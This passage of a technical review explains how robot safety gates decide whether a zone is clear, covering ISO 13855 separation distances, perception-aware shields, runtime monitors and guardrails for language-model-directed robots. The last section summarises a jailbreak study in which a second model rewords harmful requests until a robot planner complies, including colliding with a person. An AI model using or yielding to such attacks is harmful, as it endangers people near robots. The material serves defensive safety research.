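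How quickly a fact goes out of date depends on what can change it. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez use their map of observed space only for short periods and expect the robot to rebuild it when re-entering a room, because objects may have moved. Rebuilding it then may be enough for a room with little traffic, but a factory floor needs continuous checks.

Even continuous checks leave a gap, because the sensor, the logic and the brakes all take time to respond. ISO 13855, a standard revised in 2024, deals with this by turning time into distance. In it, ISO defines the separation distance as the minimum distance between the point where a protective device detects someone and the hazard zone. It must be long enough that the person can't reach the hazard before the dangerous movement has ended. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment,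 gives the general formula:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

K is a person's approach speed, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand. T is the total response time, from detection until the machine has stopped, with an allowance for tolerances. If engineers measure it, they use the longest of ten measurements. D_DS is how far part of the body can get past the device before triggering it, and Z covers factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes.

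Suppose a light curtain and the arm's brakes together take 0.5 s to stop the arm. A walking person covers 800 mm in that time. If a hand can get 100 mm through the curtain before triggering it, and Z is 50 mm, the curtain must be at least 950 mm from the nearest point the arm can reach.

The rule doesn't require an estimate of how often people walk in, because it assumes someone could do so at any moment. It does rely on an assumed speed. The ISO standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over.

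US regulations for mechanical presses use a simpler version. According to OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, an online guide from the US workplace safety regulator, the distance must exceed 63 inches per second (1.6 m/s) multiplied by the press's stopping time. OSHA adds that this formula leaves out several necessary factors, including the response times of the sensor and the control system.

When the robot itself moves, the required distance changes continuously with the speeds and directions of both the robot and the person, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* explains. AI perception can increase the distance considerably, because neural networks take time to process an image. Bricher and Müller had the robot's controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera, and measured how long it took until the robot had slowed to a safe speed:

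| What the network finds | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time | Upper estimate of depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of joints | 305 ms | 488 mm | 206 mm |
| A box around the person | 370 ms | 592 mm | 399 mm |
| The person's outline | 559 ms | 894 mm | 334 mm |
| The area of each body part | 812 ms | 1,299 mm | 151 mm |

The method with the smallest depth error was also the slowest. Compared with the method that finds the joints, it needs 55 mm less allowance for depth error but 811 mm more for delay. A faster processor would shorten the delay. But these figures use the longest delays seen in five minutes of testing for each method, and a safety calculation has to use the worst case, including hardware faults, which may be longer.

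With all four methods, the robot still finished a screw-tightening task sooner than it did with a conventional laser scanner, by up to about 15%. Bricher and Müller tested one task with one person, and they describe the work as a feasibility study rather than a certified safety system.

### A third verdict

After a single "clear" reading, the gate can do better than permit or block by taking a second, independent reading before it decides. If a needless stop counts as a loss of 1, the harm counts as a loss of 10,000. Permitting after the first reading then has an expected loss of about 5, and blocking has an expected loss of about 1. Taking a second reading before deciding reduces the expected loss to about 0.3, plus any loss from the reading itself. The second reading is therefore the best choice as long as it adds a loss of less than about 0.7. A gate can include this option as a third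 verdict, "unknown", which keeps the arm still and triggers another reading.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez make looking part of the robot's plan, an approach called planning in belief space. They write goals and preconditions as statements about the robot's belief, for example "with probability greater than 0.95, the cup is in the cupboard". The robot can check this statement exactly because the probability is stored in its memory. Looking has preconditions and effects like any other action, but it changes only the robot's belief.

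An optimal plan would specify what to do after every possible reading, but computing one takes far too long when there are many objects. The planner instead produces a single sequence of actions, carries out the first action and updates the belief. If the updated belief no longer fits the plan, the planner makes a new one.

In the simplest example, an object is in one of three places, and the robot must become 95% sure that it is in place 0. The robot's attempts to move the object fail 20% of the time. When the robot looks at a place, it misses an object that is there 20% of the time and reports one that isn't there 10% of the time. Seeing the object in place 0 makes the robot 95% sure only if it was already about 70% sure. Moves fail too often for a move alone to make the robot 95% sure, so any plan that moves the object to place 0 must end with a look.

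The robot starts with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50% that the object is in places 0, 1 and 2. It looks in place 0, then place 2, then place 0 again, finds nothing each time, and makes a new plan after each look. It then finds the object in place 1 and moves it to place 0. The robot now assigns a probability of about 75% to the object being there, and a final look that detects the object raises this to 96%.

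The full system worked in simulation and on a real PR2 research robot that moved objects on tables. It looked only as much as the task required. In one run, it very precisely located the cup it had to move and left the position of a second, irrelevant cup uncertain.

Some of its simplifications would be unsafe in an interlock. The part that tracks object positions ignores the possibility that the camera misses an object. The planner also uses a rough model of how actions change the belief, on the grounds that the robot can correct most planning errors after its next observation. An interlock can't rely on later correction when an error could injure someone.

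### Thresholds for planning and for safety

Wu and Yu apply the third verdict, "uncertain", to the output of a neural network. The network assigns a probability to each statement about a table scene, such as "block A is on block B" or "nothing is on block A". The planner treats a statement as true if its probability is above 0.7, false if it is below 0.3, and uncertain in between. If an uncertain statement matters to the plan, the robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, then evaluates the scene again.

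Wu and Yu trained the network on about 10,000 computer-generated scenes and tested the whole system in simulation on three goals: a simple stack, a deeper stack, and clearing one object while stacking others. It succeeded in 94%, 90% and 88% of the 50 trials for each goal, or 90.7% on average. Without the extra looks, the average was 86.0%. The difference is about seven trials in 150, so this is modest evidence that the extra looks help, although Wu and Yu report the difference as statistically significant. In a separate test with five household objects, the extra looks raised the success rate from 78% to 88%.

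They also varied the threshold:

| Threshold for "true" | Extra looks per trial | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 82.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 88.0% |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 90.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 85.0% |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 78.0% |

A low threshold lets the robot act on doubtful statements. Wu and Yu attribute the decline above 0.7 to the robot looking too much, which slows it down. The best threshold depends on the scenes, and was 0.6 in the test with household objects. They also derive an optimal threshold of 0.73 from a formula, but the formula gives 0.21 with their own fitted numbers, so only the trials support the choice of 0.7.

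These trials measured how often the robot completed its task and did not weigh dangerous mistakes separately. Under the cost formula, a threshold of 0.7, which accepts a 30% chance of being wrong, makes sense if a false permit is at most 2.3 times as bad as a false block. That may be reasonable for stacking blocks, where a mistake means picking up a block again. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's 95% threshold corresponds to a ratio of 19. The robot arm, with a ratio of 10,000, needs a threshold of 99.99%.

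It makes sense to keep a moderate threshold for statements such as "block A is on block B" and set a much stricter one for "zone clear". Raising the threshold to 99.99% for the whole planner would be a poor solution, since success already fell to 78% at a threshold of 90%. The strict threshold also needs its own evidence of calibration, because a network that is accurate enough at 70% may be badly wrong at 99.99%.

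Actions taken to get a better view also need safety checks. Pushing an obstacle aside to see behind it could hit a person standing there. Safer options for an interlock are to use a second fixed camera, turn the first one, or prompt a worker to confirm that the zone is empty.

The designer must also decide what the system does if the answer is still "unknown" after the last look. Wu and Yu's system makes at most three attempts. On the third, it plans with the statements it considers certain, even if an important one remains uncertain. A safety gate must instead block the action if the answer is still unknown.

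## What can be proved about safety when perception makes errors?

A gate checks one action at a time, but some machines get into danger through a series of actions that each looked acceptable. For example, an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway can drift slightly left several times and end up on the grass. A shield is a runtime filter that accounts for such sequences. It uses a model of how the machine behaves to remove actions that are too dangerous. If the model is correct, engineers can prove a limit on the risk of a whole run.

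### A shield for perfect perception

Safety is easiest to prove when the machine always knows its true state. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) start from this case in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, using a simulated taxiing system as their example. A camera photographs the taxiway, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position, and a controller steers left, right or straight ahead. Their model of the system divides the distance from the centre line into five ranges and the heading into three, which gives 15 states. The aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The model is a Markov decision process, which means it gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. It uses probabilities because the same action can have different results. For example, wind may push the aircraft left even when the controller steers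 straight ahead.

For each action, the shield calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps, assuming the machine takes this action now and the safest available actions afterwards. It permits the action if this risk is at most a fixed limit *r*. Near the left edge, for example, the risk might be 0.9 for steering left, 0.15 for going straight and 0.02 for steering right. With a limit of 0.1, the shield would permit only steering right.

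Scarbro and colleagues prove that if the machine starts in a safe state and never runs out of permitted actions, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *N* steps is at most

1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

Over 20 steps, this is 18% with a limit of 0.01 and 88% with a limit of 0.1, and 88% is hardly a guarantee. Looking further ahead may make a particular machine safer, but it does not improve the formula.

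The condition about running out of actions matters because a fixed limit can create stuck states, in which the shield permits nothing. Some earlier shields avoided this by comparing each action with the safest one available in the same state, so they always permitted at least one action. But the safest action may still be very dangerous, so these shields give no guarantee for a whole run. Stuck states can occur even with perfect perception. For example, a shield that looks five steps ahead could let a vehicle into a dead end six steps long.

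Scarbro and colleagues suggest that the machine then halt, take another reading or alert a human operator. The choice depends on the machine, since an aircraft can usually stop on a taxiway but not in flight.

When perception makes errors, a correct shield can cause an accident. If the aircraft is near the right edge but the network reports that it is near the left edge, the shield permits only a right turn, toward the edge it is already near.

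### Permitting what is safe in every likely state

The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues handles perception errors by considering several possible states at once. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces the network's single estimate of the state with a set of estimates. The user chooses how often the set should contain the true state, for example 95% of the time.

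In a common version of the method, engineers take, say, 999 labelled images that the network did not see in training and record the probability it gave to the true state in each. They then find the 950th highest of these probabilities, which might be 0.08. For each new image, the set contains every state that the network gives a probability of at least 0.08. If all 1,000 images are ranked by the probability given to their true state, the new image is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so its true state has a 95% chance of being in the set.

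The shield permits an action only if the perfect-perception shield would permit it in every state in the set. If the network gives 0.70 to "centre", 0.22 to "slightly left" and less than 0.08 to every other state, the set contains only the first two. If steering left is acceptable at the centre but not slightly left of it, the shield blocks it. If the set contains both "far left" and "far right", there may be no steering command that is safe in both, in which case the shield permits none.

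The argument about the ranking requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, like cards from one shuffled pack. This is hard to ensure for a moving machine. Scarbro and colleagues collected their images by placing a simulated robot at random positions on a taxiway. In operation, the controller and the shield determine which positions the aircraft reaches, so the mix of images changes. A possible remedy is to collect new images with the shielded system, recalibrate and repeat, but Scarbro and colleagues leave this to future work. They also leave to future work a proof that the conformal shield keeps the machine safe.

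The 95% coverage is also an average over all images. Someone is in the robot cell's zone 1% of the time, so a network that always returned a set containing only "clear" would be right 99% of the time. It would satisfy the 95% requirement and miss every person. A designer who uses conformal prediction for an interlock therefore needs to check coverage separately for images that contain people.

Scarbro and colleagues calculated how often the shielded aircraft would fail, get stuck or complete a run of up to 30 steps. They compared the conformal shield with an ordinary shield that relies on the network's single answer. With sets designed to contain the true state 95% of the time, the conformal shield completed more runs than the ordinary one. Raising that rate to 99% or 99.5% made the sets larger. The aircraft then failed less often, but largely because it was very likely to get stuck first.

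### Considering every possible state

The conformal shield judges each image separately, but earlier readings also help locate the aircraft, because one that was near the left edge a moment ago can't be near the right edge now. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes and tests a shield designed by Carr and colleagues that uses this history.

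This "support-based" shield keeps a list of all states that are possible given every action and reading so far. Software computes in advance which lists guarantee that the machine can stay safe, and the shield permits only actions that maintain this guarantee. The method ignores probabilities, so engineers need to know only which readings can occur in which states, not how often. The guarantee holds even if known errors become more frequent, as long as no new kind of error appears.

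For the same reason, the shield can be useless with an ordinary detector. If the camera in the robot cell can miss a person, "someone is in the zone" remains possible after any number of "clear" readings, and the arm never moves. The shield treats a state with a probability of 0.01% the same as one with 49%. In Scarbro and Mangal's taxiing model, no list of states had a continuation that was certain to be safe, so the support-based shield blocked almost every run from the first step.

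### Bounding the error rates

Scarbro and Mangal's own shield uses the probability of each reading in each true state, but allows for error in these probabilities, which engineers estimate from labelled data. If a detector misses 5 of 100 people in a test, the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals, gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3% for the true miss rate. With 50 misses among 1,000 people, the interval is narrower, from 3.7% to 6.5%.

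The proof requires all the intervals to be right. A system with 16 states and 16 possible readings has 256 probabilities, one for each pair of state and reading, and each has its own interval. To be 95% confident that all the intervals are right, engineers can allow each one only about a 0.02% chance of being wrong, which makes the intervals wider.

When each error rate is given as an interval, Bayes' rule produces one belief for each combination of error rates consistent with the data, rather than a single belief. The interval shield calculates how likely the action is to be safe under each belief and permits it only if the lowest probability reaches a threshold.

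Scarbro and Mangal illustrate this with two unnamed states. Suppose that state 1 means "zone empty" and state 2 "zone occupied", and that nobody enters or leaves between readings. The detector is a poor one, with these probabilities:

| True state | Reading "clear" | Reading "person" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (empty) | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 2 (occupied) | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The two probabilities in each row must add up to 1, which narrows the probability of "clear" to between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. Before the reading, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector then reports "clear".

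The new probability of state 1 is lowest if the old one was 0.4, an empty zone produces "clear" as rarely as possible (0.7), and an occupied zone produces it as often as possible (0.4):

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.538

The opposite choices give the highest value:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.871

If moving the arm is safe only in state 1, the shield uses the lower figure, 0.538. It blocks the movement if the threshold is 0.6 and permits it if the threshold is 0.5. A shield that used only the middle of each range would compute a single probability of 0.73 and permit the movement at either threshold.

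With more states, the exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to calculate, because the number of extreme cases can grow exponentially with the number of readings. The shield therefore stores only a lower and an upper bound for the probability of each state, and updates them after each reading by solving a series of linear optimization problems. These bounds include some beliefs that the exact set excludes, so the shield may block an action unnecessarily, but it won't permit one that the exact calculation would block.

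### How the guarantee shrinks over many steps

A run consists of many permitted actions, each with some chance of being wrong. Let β be the shield's threshold. Let γ be the probability that the machine stays within a chosen set of safe states after an action that really is permissible in its true state. If the machine starts in that set and the true error rates lie within their intervals, Scarbro and Mangal prove that

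P(safe for *H* steps) ≥ (βγ)^*H*

The guarantee itself holds only with some probability, because the intervals come from a random sample of data. An unlucky sample can give intervals that miss the true error rates, and the bound then doesn't apply. The user chooses the acceptable probability of this happening, for example 5%.

In all four of their test domains, γ is 1, so an agent that always knew its state and obeyed the shield would never fail. Even then, the guarantee shrinks quickly with the number of steps:

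| Threshold β | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A threshold of 95% per step guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe over 20 steps. For the robot arm, the cost calculation gave a threshold of 99.99%. At that threshold, an arm that starts 1,000 times a day would be guaranteed a 90% chance of getting through a day without a false permit, but only a 5% chance of getting through a month.

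These guarantees are lower limits, and actual results can be much better. In the taxiing tests with a threshold of 0.95, the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs. With a threshold of 0.90, it did so in 74.5%, although the guarantee was only 12%. The guarantee is lower because the proof assumes the worst permitted risk at every step, while most steps carry less. Part of the difference also arises because runs that end in a stuck state count as avoiding failure, so even a shield that blocked every action would be counted as never failing.

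### Tests in four simulated domains

Scarbro and Mangal compared the shields in four simulated domains. In the first, the aircraft must stay on the taxiway for 20 steps. In the second, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles and can distinguish only three kinds of reading across 50 states. The third is CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. The fourth is a grid the same size as the second one, in which the agent must also avoid running out of fuel.

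A neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposed the actions. If the shield blocked a proposal, the system took a random permitted action instead. Each shield completed 200 runs per condition at each of nine thresholds between 0.50 and 0.95. The following results are for the threshold at which each shield failed least often:

| Domain | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
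| Taxiing | Interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Taxiing | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing | Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Obstacle grid | Interval | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Obstacle grid | Single belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle grid | Support-based | 1–2% | 98–99% | about 0% |

The single-belief shield applies Bayes' rule with the best estimate of each error rate and ignores the uncertainty in those estimates. In taxiing, the interval shield failed less often than the single-belief shield and completed slightly more runs. With 200 runs each, chance alone would produce a difference in failures this large about 3% of the time. Choosing the best of nine thresholds after the fact weakens the evidence somewhat further. When Scarbro and Mangal searched the intervals for the error rates that caused the most failures, the interval shield failed in 27% of taxiing runs,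 compared with 37.5% for the single-belief shield.

On the obstacle grid, the choice between the two is less clear. Out of every 100 runs, the interval shield prevented 10 failures but caused 28 more stuck states. The shield is worthwhile if a failure is more than 2.8 times as bad as getting stuck, which is probably true for a collision but not for a robot vacuum cleaner bumping into a chair.

The interval shield was too slow for the other two domains. Where it ran, it took between a hundred and a hundred thousand times as long as the simpler shields, so it suits small models or machines that decide infrequently. A version that needs less computation follows 500 sample beliefs instead of calculating bounds. Its results in taxiing were close to the interval shield's, with 26.5% of runs failed and 26.5% stuck, but it has no guarantee because the sample may not include the worst belief.

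The extra calculation isn't always useful. In CartPole, the readings almost identify the state, and every shield that could run completed 97% to 99% of its runs at its best threshold. In the fuel domain, the shield that used only the latest reading completed about 97% of runs at a low threshold. The sampling version never failed at its safest setting, but it got stuck in every run.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shield with the conformal one using a different set of perception data for the taxiing model, so these results can't be compared with those in the table. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and completed only 2%. The interval shield failed in 32%, got stuck in 46% and completed 22%. At the settings that completed the most runs, the conformal shield completed 25% but failed in nearly all the rest. The single-belief shield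 completed the most, at 38%.

None of these failure rates would be acceptable for a real aircraft. With a poor perception system, the shield mostly replaces failures with stuck states in the taxiing and obstacle domains. A more accurate network could reduce both.

### Assumptions behind the proofs

The tests drew their simulated readings from the same intervals that the interval shield used, so they show how well the method works when its assumptions hold. They do not show whether those assumptions would hold on a real taxiway.

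One assumption is that the error rate in each state stays within its interval. The machine can visit the states in different proportions than it did during data collection, because the interval shield has a separate error rate for each state. This is an advantage over conformal prediction, whose basic guarantee depends on the mix of states. But if engineers collected all their labelled images in the morning, the miss rate in low evening sun could fall outside the intervals. More morning images would narrow the intervals without making the shield safer in the evening.

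The model also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the current state. Errors that persist from one picture to the next, such as those caused by the pillar in the robot cell, break this assumption and make the calculated beliefs far too confident. Engineers could repair the model by adding "person behind the pillar" as a separate state with its own high miss rate, but this works only for causes of error that somebody has thought of.

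Finally, the interval shield needs exact probabilities for how the state changes. These may be available for an aircraft's steering, which engineers can measure, but nobody has an exact model of when people walk into a robot cell. Even for the aircraft, the proof covers a simplified version that treats all positions within a range as the same state, though a real aircraft could be at the safe or the dangerous end of that range. Other methods can bound the error from such simplifications. Scarbro and Mangal explain how their guarantee could in principle account for this error, but it does not currently do so.

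### Monitoring with missing or scrambled events

Runtime verification needs less information about the machine than a shield does. It checks a running system against a rule, such as "the arm never moves while the guard is open", and raises an alarm if the system breaks it. A program called a monitor does the checking by reading a trace, the sequence of events that the system reports. In lecture notes titled *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) describes monitors that return "true", "false" or "?". The monitor returns "?" as long as the events so far leave both "true" and "false" possible.

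For some questions, a monitor's verdict stays at "?" forever. In one of Bollig's examples, a system sends the same signal at every step whether or not an internal fault has occurred. No monitor can detect this fault, however much computing power it has, because the faulty and normal traces are identical. In another example, every fault leads to a different signal, but the delay has no upper limit. A monitor will eventually detect each of these faults, which may be good enough for scheduling repairs, but an interlock needs to detect the fault before someone gets hurt.

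Unreliable connections add to the problem. Messages from NASA's Curiosity rover sometimes arrive out of order or days late. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) mentions that missing data from drones can produce spurious readings, which engineers handle by adjusting monitors manually. A monitor that treats an incomplete trace as complete may miss a violation or report one that never happened (*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, 2020).

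Whether errors in the event stream matter depends on the rule and the kind of error. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, model four kinds: events can disappear, change into other events, appear twice or swap places. Take the statement "the guard has been opened at some point during this shift". If events only swap places, the monitor's verdict is still right, because order is irrelevant. If events can disappear, a "true" verdict remains trustworthy, since a message that the guard opened can arrive only if it did open. But the absence of such a message is only weak evidence that the guard stayed closed. If events can change into other events, even a "true" verdict may be wrong.

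When events are lost, only a verdict of violation is trustworthy for the rule "the arm never moved while the guard was open". If each event records the state of both the arm and the guard, a single event showing the arm moving with the guard open proves a violation, however many other events are lost. Swapped events can make the verdict wrong for a rule about order, such as "someone checked the zone before the arm moved", because a swap can make a correct sequence look like a violation or hide a real one.

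Kauffman and colleagues prove that if no single change of a given kind can alter a rule's verdicts, then no number of such changes can. Engineers therefore only need to check the effect of one lost or swapped event. Kauffman and colleagues also conclude that many of the most common rules can still be monitored over unreliable connections.

They assume that the monitor can't detect which events are missing. A monitor that can locate the gap can sometimes work around it. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) give an example in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*. A monitor checks that the sum of a processor's last three load readings does not exceed 15. The first reading is missing, but the monitor can use the assumption that it was between 1 and 5. The next three readings are 4, 5 and 7.

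The monitor keeps a running total, adding each new reading and subtracting the one that is now too old. After the third reading, the total is between 10 and 14. The monitor then adds the fourth reading, 7, and subtracts the first, which is missing. If it works only with ranges, the new total is between 12 and 20, so it can't determine whether the sum exceeds 15. If it instead writes the missing reading as *x*, the total is *x* + 4 + 5 + 7 − *x* = 16, which is a definite violation.

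The monitor that works with ranges does not record that it added and subtracted the same unknown number. The interval shield loses information in a similar way when it stores separate bounds for each state, which is one reason it blocks some actions unnecessarily. Keeping every unknown as a symbol avoids this loss, but the formulas can grow with the length of the trace. Kallwies and colleagues prove that a fixed amount of memory is enough for rules that use only true-or-false values or only linear arithmetic, but not for rules that combine the two.

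None of the probability bounds for shields covers deliberate corruption of the inputs. Al-Eryani (2026) argues in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that this is because engineers can bound the rate of random errors but not the rate of errors an attacker introduces.

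## Who decides that a condition holds in robots directed by language models?

An attacker who cannot tamper with a robot's sensors may still be able to talk to the robot. In some robots, a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, turns everyday requests such as "bring me a bottle of water" into a sequence of robot actions. LLMs sometimes misunderstand requests, and users can trick them into accepting dangerous ones. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested an attack in which a second LLM keeps rewording a harmful request until the robot's planner complies. Without protection, the planner complied with 92% of these requests, which included blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person.

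Several research groups have placed a gate with explicit rules between the LLM and the robot. The gate blocks any plan that breaks a rule, even if a user persuaded the LLM to produce it. But the gate still needs a truth value for every predicate in its rules, and published systems obtain these values in very different ways.

### Who writes the rules

The safety chip, which Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, describe, has a person at both ends of the process. A designer states a rule in English, an LLM translates it into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert checks the translation. LTL adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false statements. In one example, "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes, in simplified notation:

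```
(not is_grabbed(pie)) until is_in(salmon, freezer)
```

The translator has replaced "fish" and "fridge" with objects from its vocabulary, and the expert has to confirm that these are correct. Software then tracks whether each predicate is true as the robot works. If the next action would break a rule, the software blocks it and sends the LLM an explanation so that the LLM can plan again.

RoboGuard, the system by Ravichandran and colleagues, starts from much vaguer rules, such as "do not harm humans". A separate LLM reads a map of regions and the objects in them, then translates the rules into LTL formulas for the robot's surroundings, such as "never go to region 3". This LLM never sees the user's request, so the request can't easily weaken the formulas. An ordinary program then checks the plan against the formulas and replaces the plan if it violates any of them.

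Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, use an LLM only at the design stage. It reads a machinery safety standard and drafts a predicate for engineers to check:

distance to the person ≥ maximum speed × signal delay + margin

The margin is 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. Once the robot is running, a fixed program evaluates the formula. The formula resembles ISO 13855's rule for placing light curtains, except that the distance keeps changing and the system has to measure it.

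In *SafeTap* (KR 2026), Rodríguez and Sánchez present a guardrail for a four-legged robot. People write its rules directly in an extended form of linear temporal logic (LTL). One rule limits the speed to level 3 out of 15 on slippery ground, and another forbids galloping on steep slopes. The system automatically generates a shield from these rules. When an LLM proposes an unsafe movement, the shield replaces it with a permitted one, such as a trot instead of a gallop. The shield satisfies the rules for every sequence of terrain and commands that the environment model allows.

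### Following one guard from command to check

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) divide the work between an LLM and a library of rules written by people. Their system, SafeGate, gives each approved task a "Task Safety Contract" with three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards are preconditions that must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions stop the robot as soon as they become true.

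One of their example commands is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". Suppose that the library has a template for hot drinks with the (invented) guard that the robot may hand over a container only if it is sealed. SafeGate would process it in six stages:

1. An LLM receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a list of the robot's abilities. It reports that the coffee could scald the daughter, and flags her age as a missing fact.
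2. SafeGate matches this hazard to the template for hot drinks and records that "container" means the cup.
3. A deterministic gate authorises the command, rejects it or asks for more information. It rejects severe hazards that no condition can prevent. If the daughter's age is critical, it asks the user, then reconsiders the command with the answer.
4. After authorisation, SafeGate compiles the contract. The guard now requires `sealed(cup)` to be true before `hand_over(cup)`. A planner receives the conditions and writes a plan that includes putting a lid on the cup.
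5. A verifier works through the plan without moving the robot, applying the expected effect of each action. After the step that puts on the lid, it marks `sealed(cup)` as true, so the plan passes.
6. The robot carries out the plan. Just before it hands over the cup, a monitor evaluates `sealed(cup)` against a "current scene snapshot". Sensor data enters here. If the predicate is false, the robot halts and the monitor rejects all further actions.

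Stage 5 assumes from the plan that the lid is on, while stage 6 requires a check of the actual cup, and Obi and colleagues do not specify what performs it. The snapshot could come from a camera and a neural network, or from a switch in the lid. It could also come from the system's record of completed actions, but then stage 6 would repeat stage 5's assumption and miss a lid that had slipped off.

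A robot in a real home would also need its sensors to produce the scene description in stage 1. An error there can be worse than a wrong truth value in stage 6. If the description lists the cup as empty, the LLM may miss the scalding hazard, and the contract will then contain no guard about the lid.

### Where the truth values come from

The systems' tests differ in how much they depended on real perception:

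| System | Who writes the rules | Source of the truth values | Test with real perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety chip | Designer, with LLM translation and expert check | Simulator; on the robot, object states supplied to the software | None |
| RoboGuard | Designer writes general rules, LLM makes them specific | Map of regions and objects | Small test with a robot that built its own map |
| SafeGate | People write templates, LLM helps select them | Written scene descriptions; on the robot, an unspecified "snapshot" | Described only in words, without figures |
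| Safety agent (Huang and colleagues) | LLM drafts from a standard, engineers check | Camera and person detector | Speed and hardware faults, but not missed people |
| SafeTap | Designers | Simulator | None |

Yang and colleagues state that the safety chip can detect every violation in advance if it has "perfect truth value functions" and a perfect model of what actions do. In simulation, the software read the locations and states of objects from the simulator. In the demonstration on a Spot robot, it had direct access to object states. They left using neural networks to judge the predicates for future work.

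SafeTap's simulator likewise generates the terrain, slope and obstacle distance and passes them to the shield. The shield accounts for the ground changing from flat to slippery at any moment, but not for a sensor that reports "flat" when the ground is slippery. In the tests, the ground was slippery about a quarter of the time. A classifier that misread slippery ground as flat 5% of the time would give the shield a false "flat" reading in about 12 of the 1,000 steps in each run. Rodríguez and Sánchez list sensor noise and uncertain perception among the unsolved problems.

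RoboGuard's test on a wheeled robot used real perception. The robot had a depth camera and a laser scanner, and built its map as it drove. In one trial, the attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rule about them and let the robot explore. When the mapping software detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a rule that kept the robot away.

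In the trial, the rule appeared in time, but much depends on the mapping software. If the software fails to detect a person, no rule protects them. The closed-world assumption applies here too, and it affects which rules exist as well as which predicates are true. The program that checks the plan can't catch the omission, because the plan breaks none of the formulas the program was given. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly compromised one would cause safety failures.

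Huang and colleagues' system comes closest to a conventional interlock. Two identical computer boards each process camera images to find people and calculate their distance from the robot. Each board also monitors the other's voltage and a regular "heartbeat" signal. Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, including one with a partly hidden worker, the longest delay from image to safety signal was 58 milliseconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 9 cm. The system detected a frozen processor in 2 milliseconds and a power problem in 38, and one board kept working while the other restarted.

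The system took about two seconds to recognise a sensor fault because its designers had set that delay to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 m in that time, so the second board has to protect people until the fault is recognised. This works when one board has a fault, but boards with the same detector will tend to miss the same people.

Huang and colleagues do not report how often the detector missed someone. Their only accuracy figures are for two additional tasks, recognising unusual objects and unusual behaviour, which they tested on a separate workstation. The average scores were 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the score on one dataset was 0.45. They present the system as a step towards certification.

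Designers can avoid this dependence by writing rules that don't need the doubtful sensor. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots that work beside people, uses a camera that is not safety-rated, but no safety invariant relies on the accuracy of the camera's measurements. The robot must stop if the camera disconnects. For a rule about the robot's position, ultrasonic beacons locate it to within about 2 cm. But beacons can't detect whether a cup has a lid or whether the person reaching for it is a child, so this approach works only for rules about what a dependable sensor can measure.

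### What a block rate measures

Yang and colleagues gave an LLM household tasks in a simulator with up to five rules at a time. When they only included the rules in its instructions, the LLM obeyed all of them in 56% of runs. With the safety chip and expert-checked formulas, it obeyed them in every run and still completed 98% of its tasks. Without the expert check, the figure fell to 84% in one set of tests and 94% in the other, which shows how much harm can come from translating rules into the wrong formulas.

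SafeTap found the same pattern in 480 simulated runs with human commands. The unprotected robot broke the rules 495 times, and the shielded robot never did. The shield also coped with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", though it reduced the robot's average speed by about a third in those runs.

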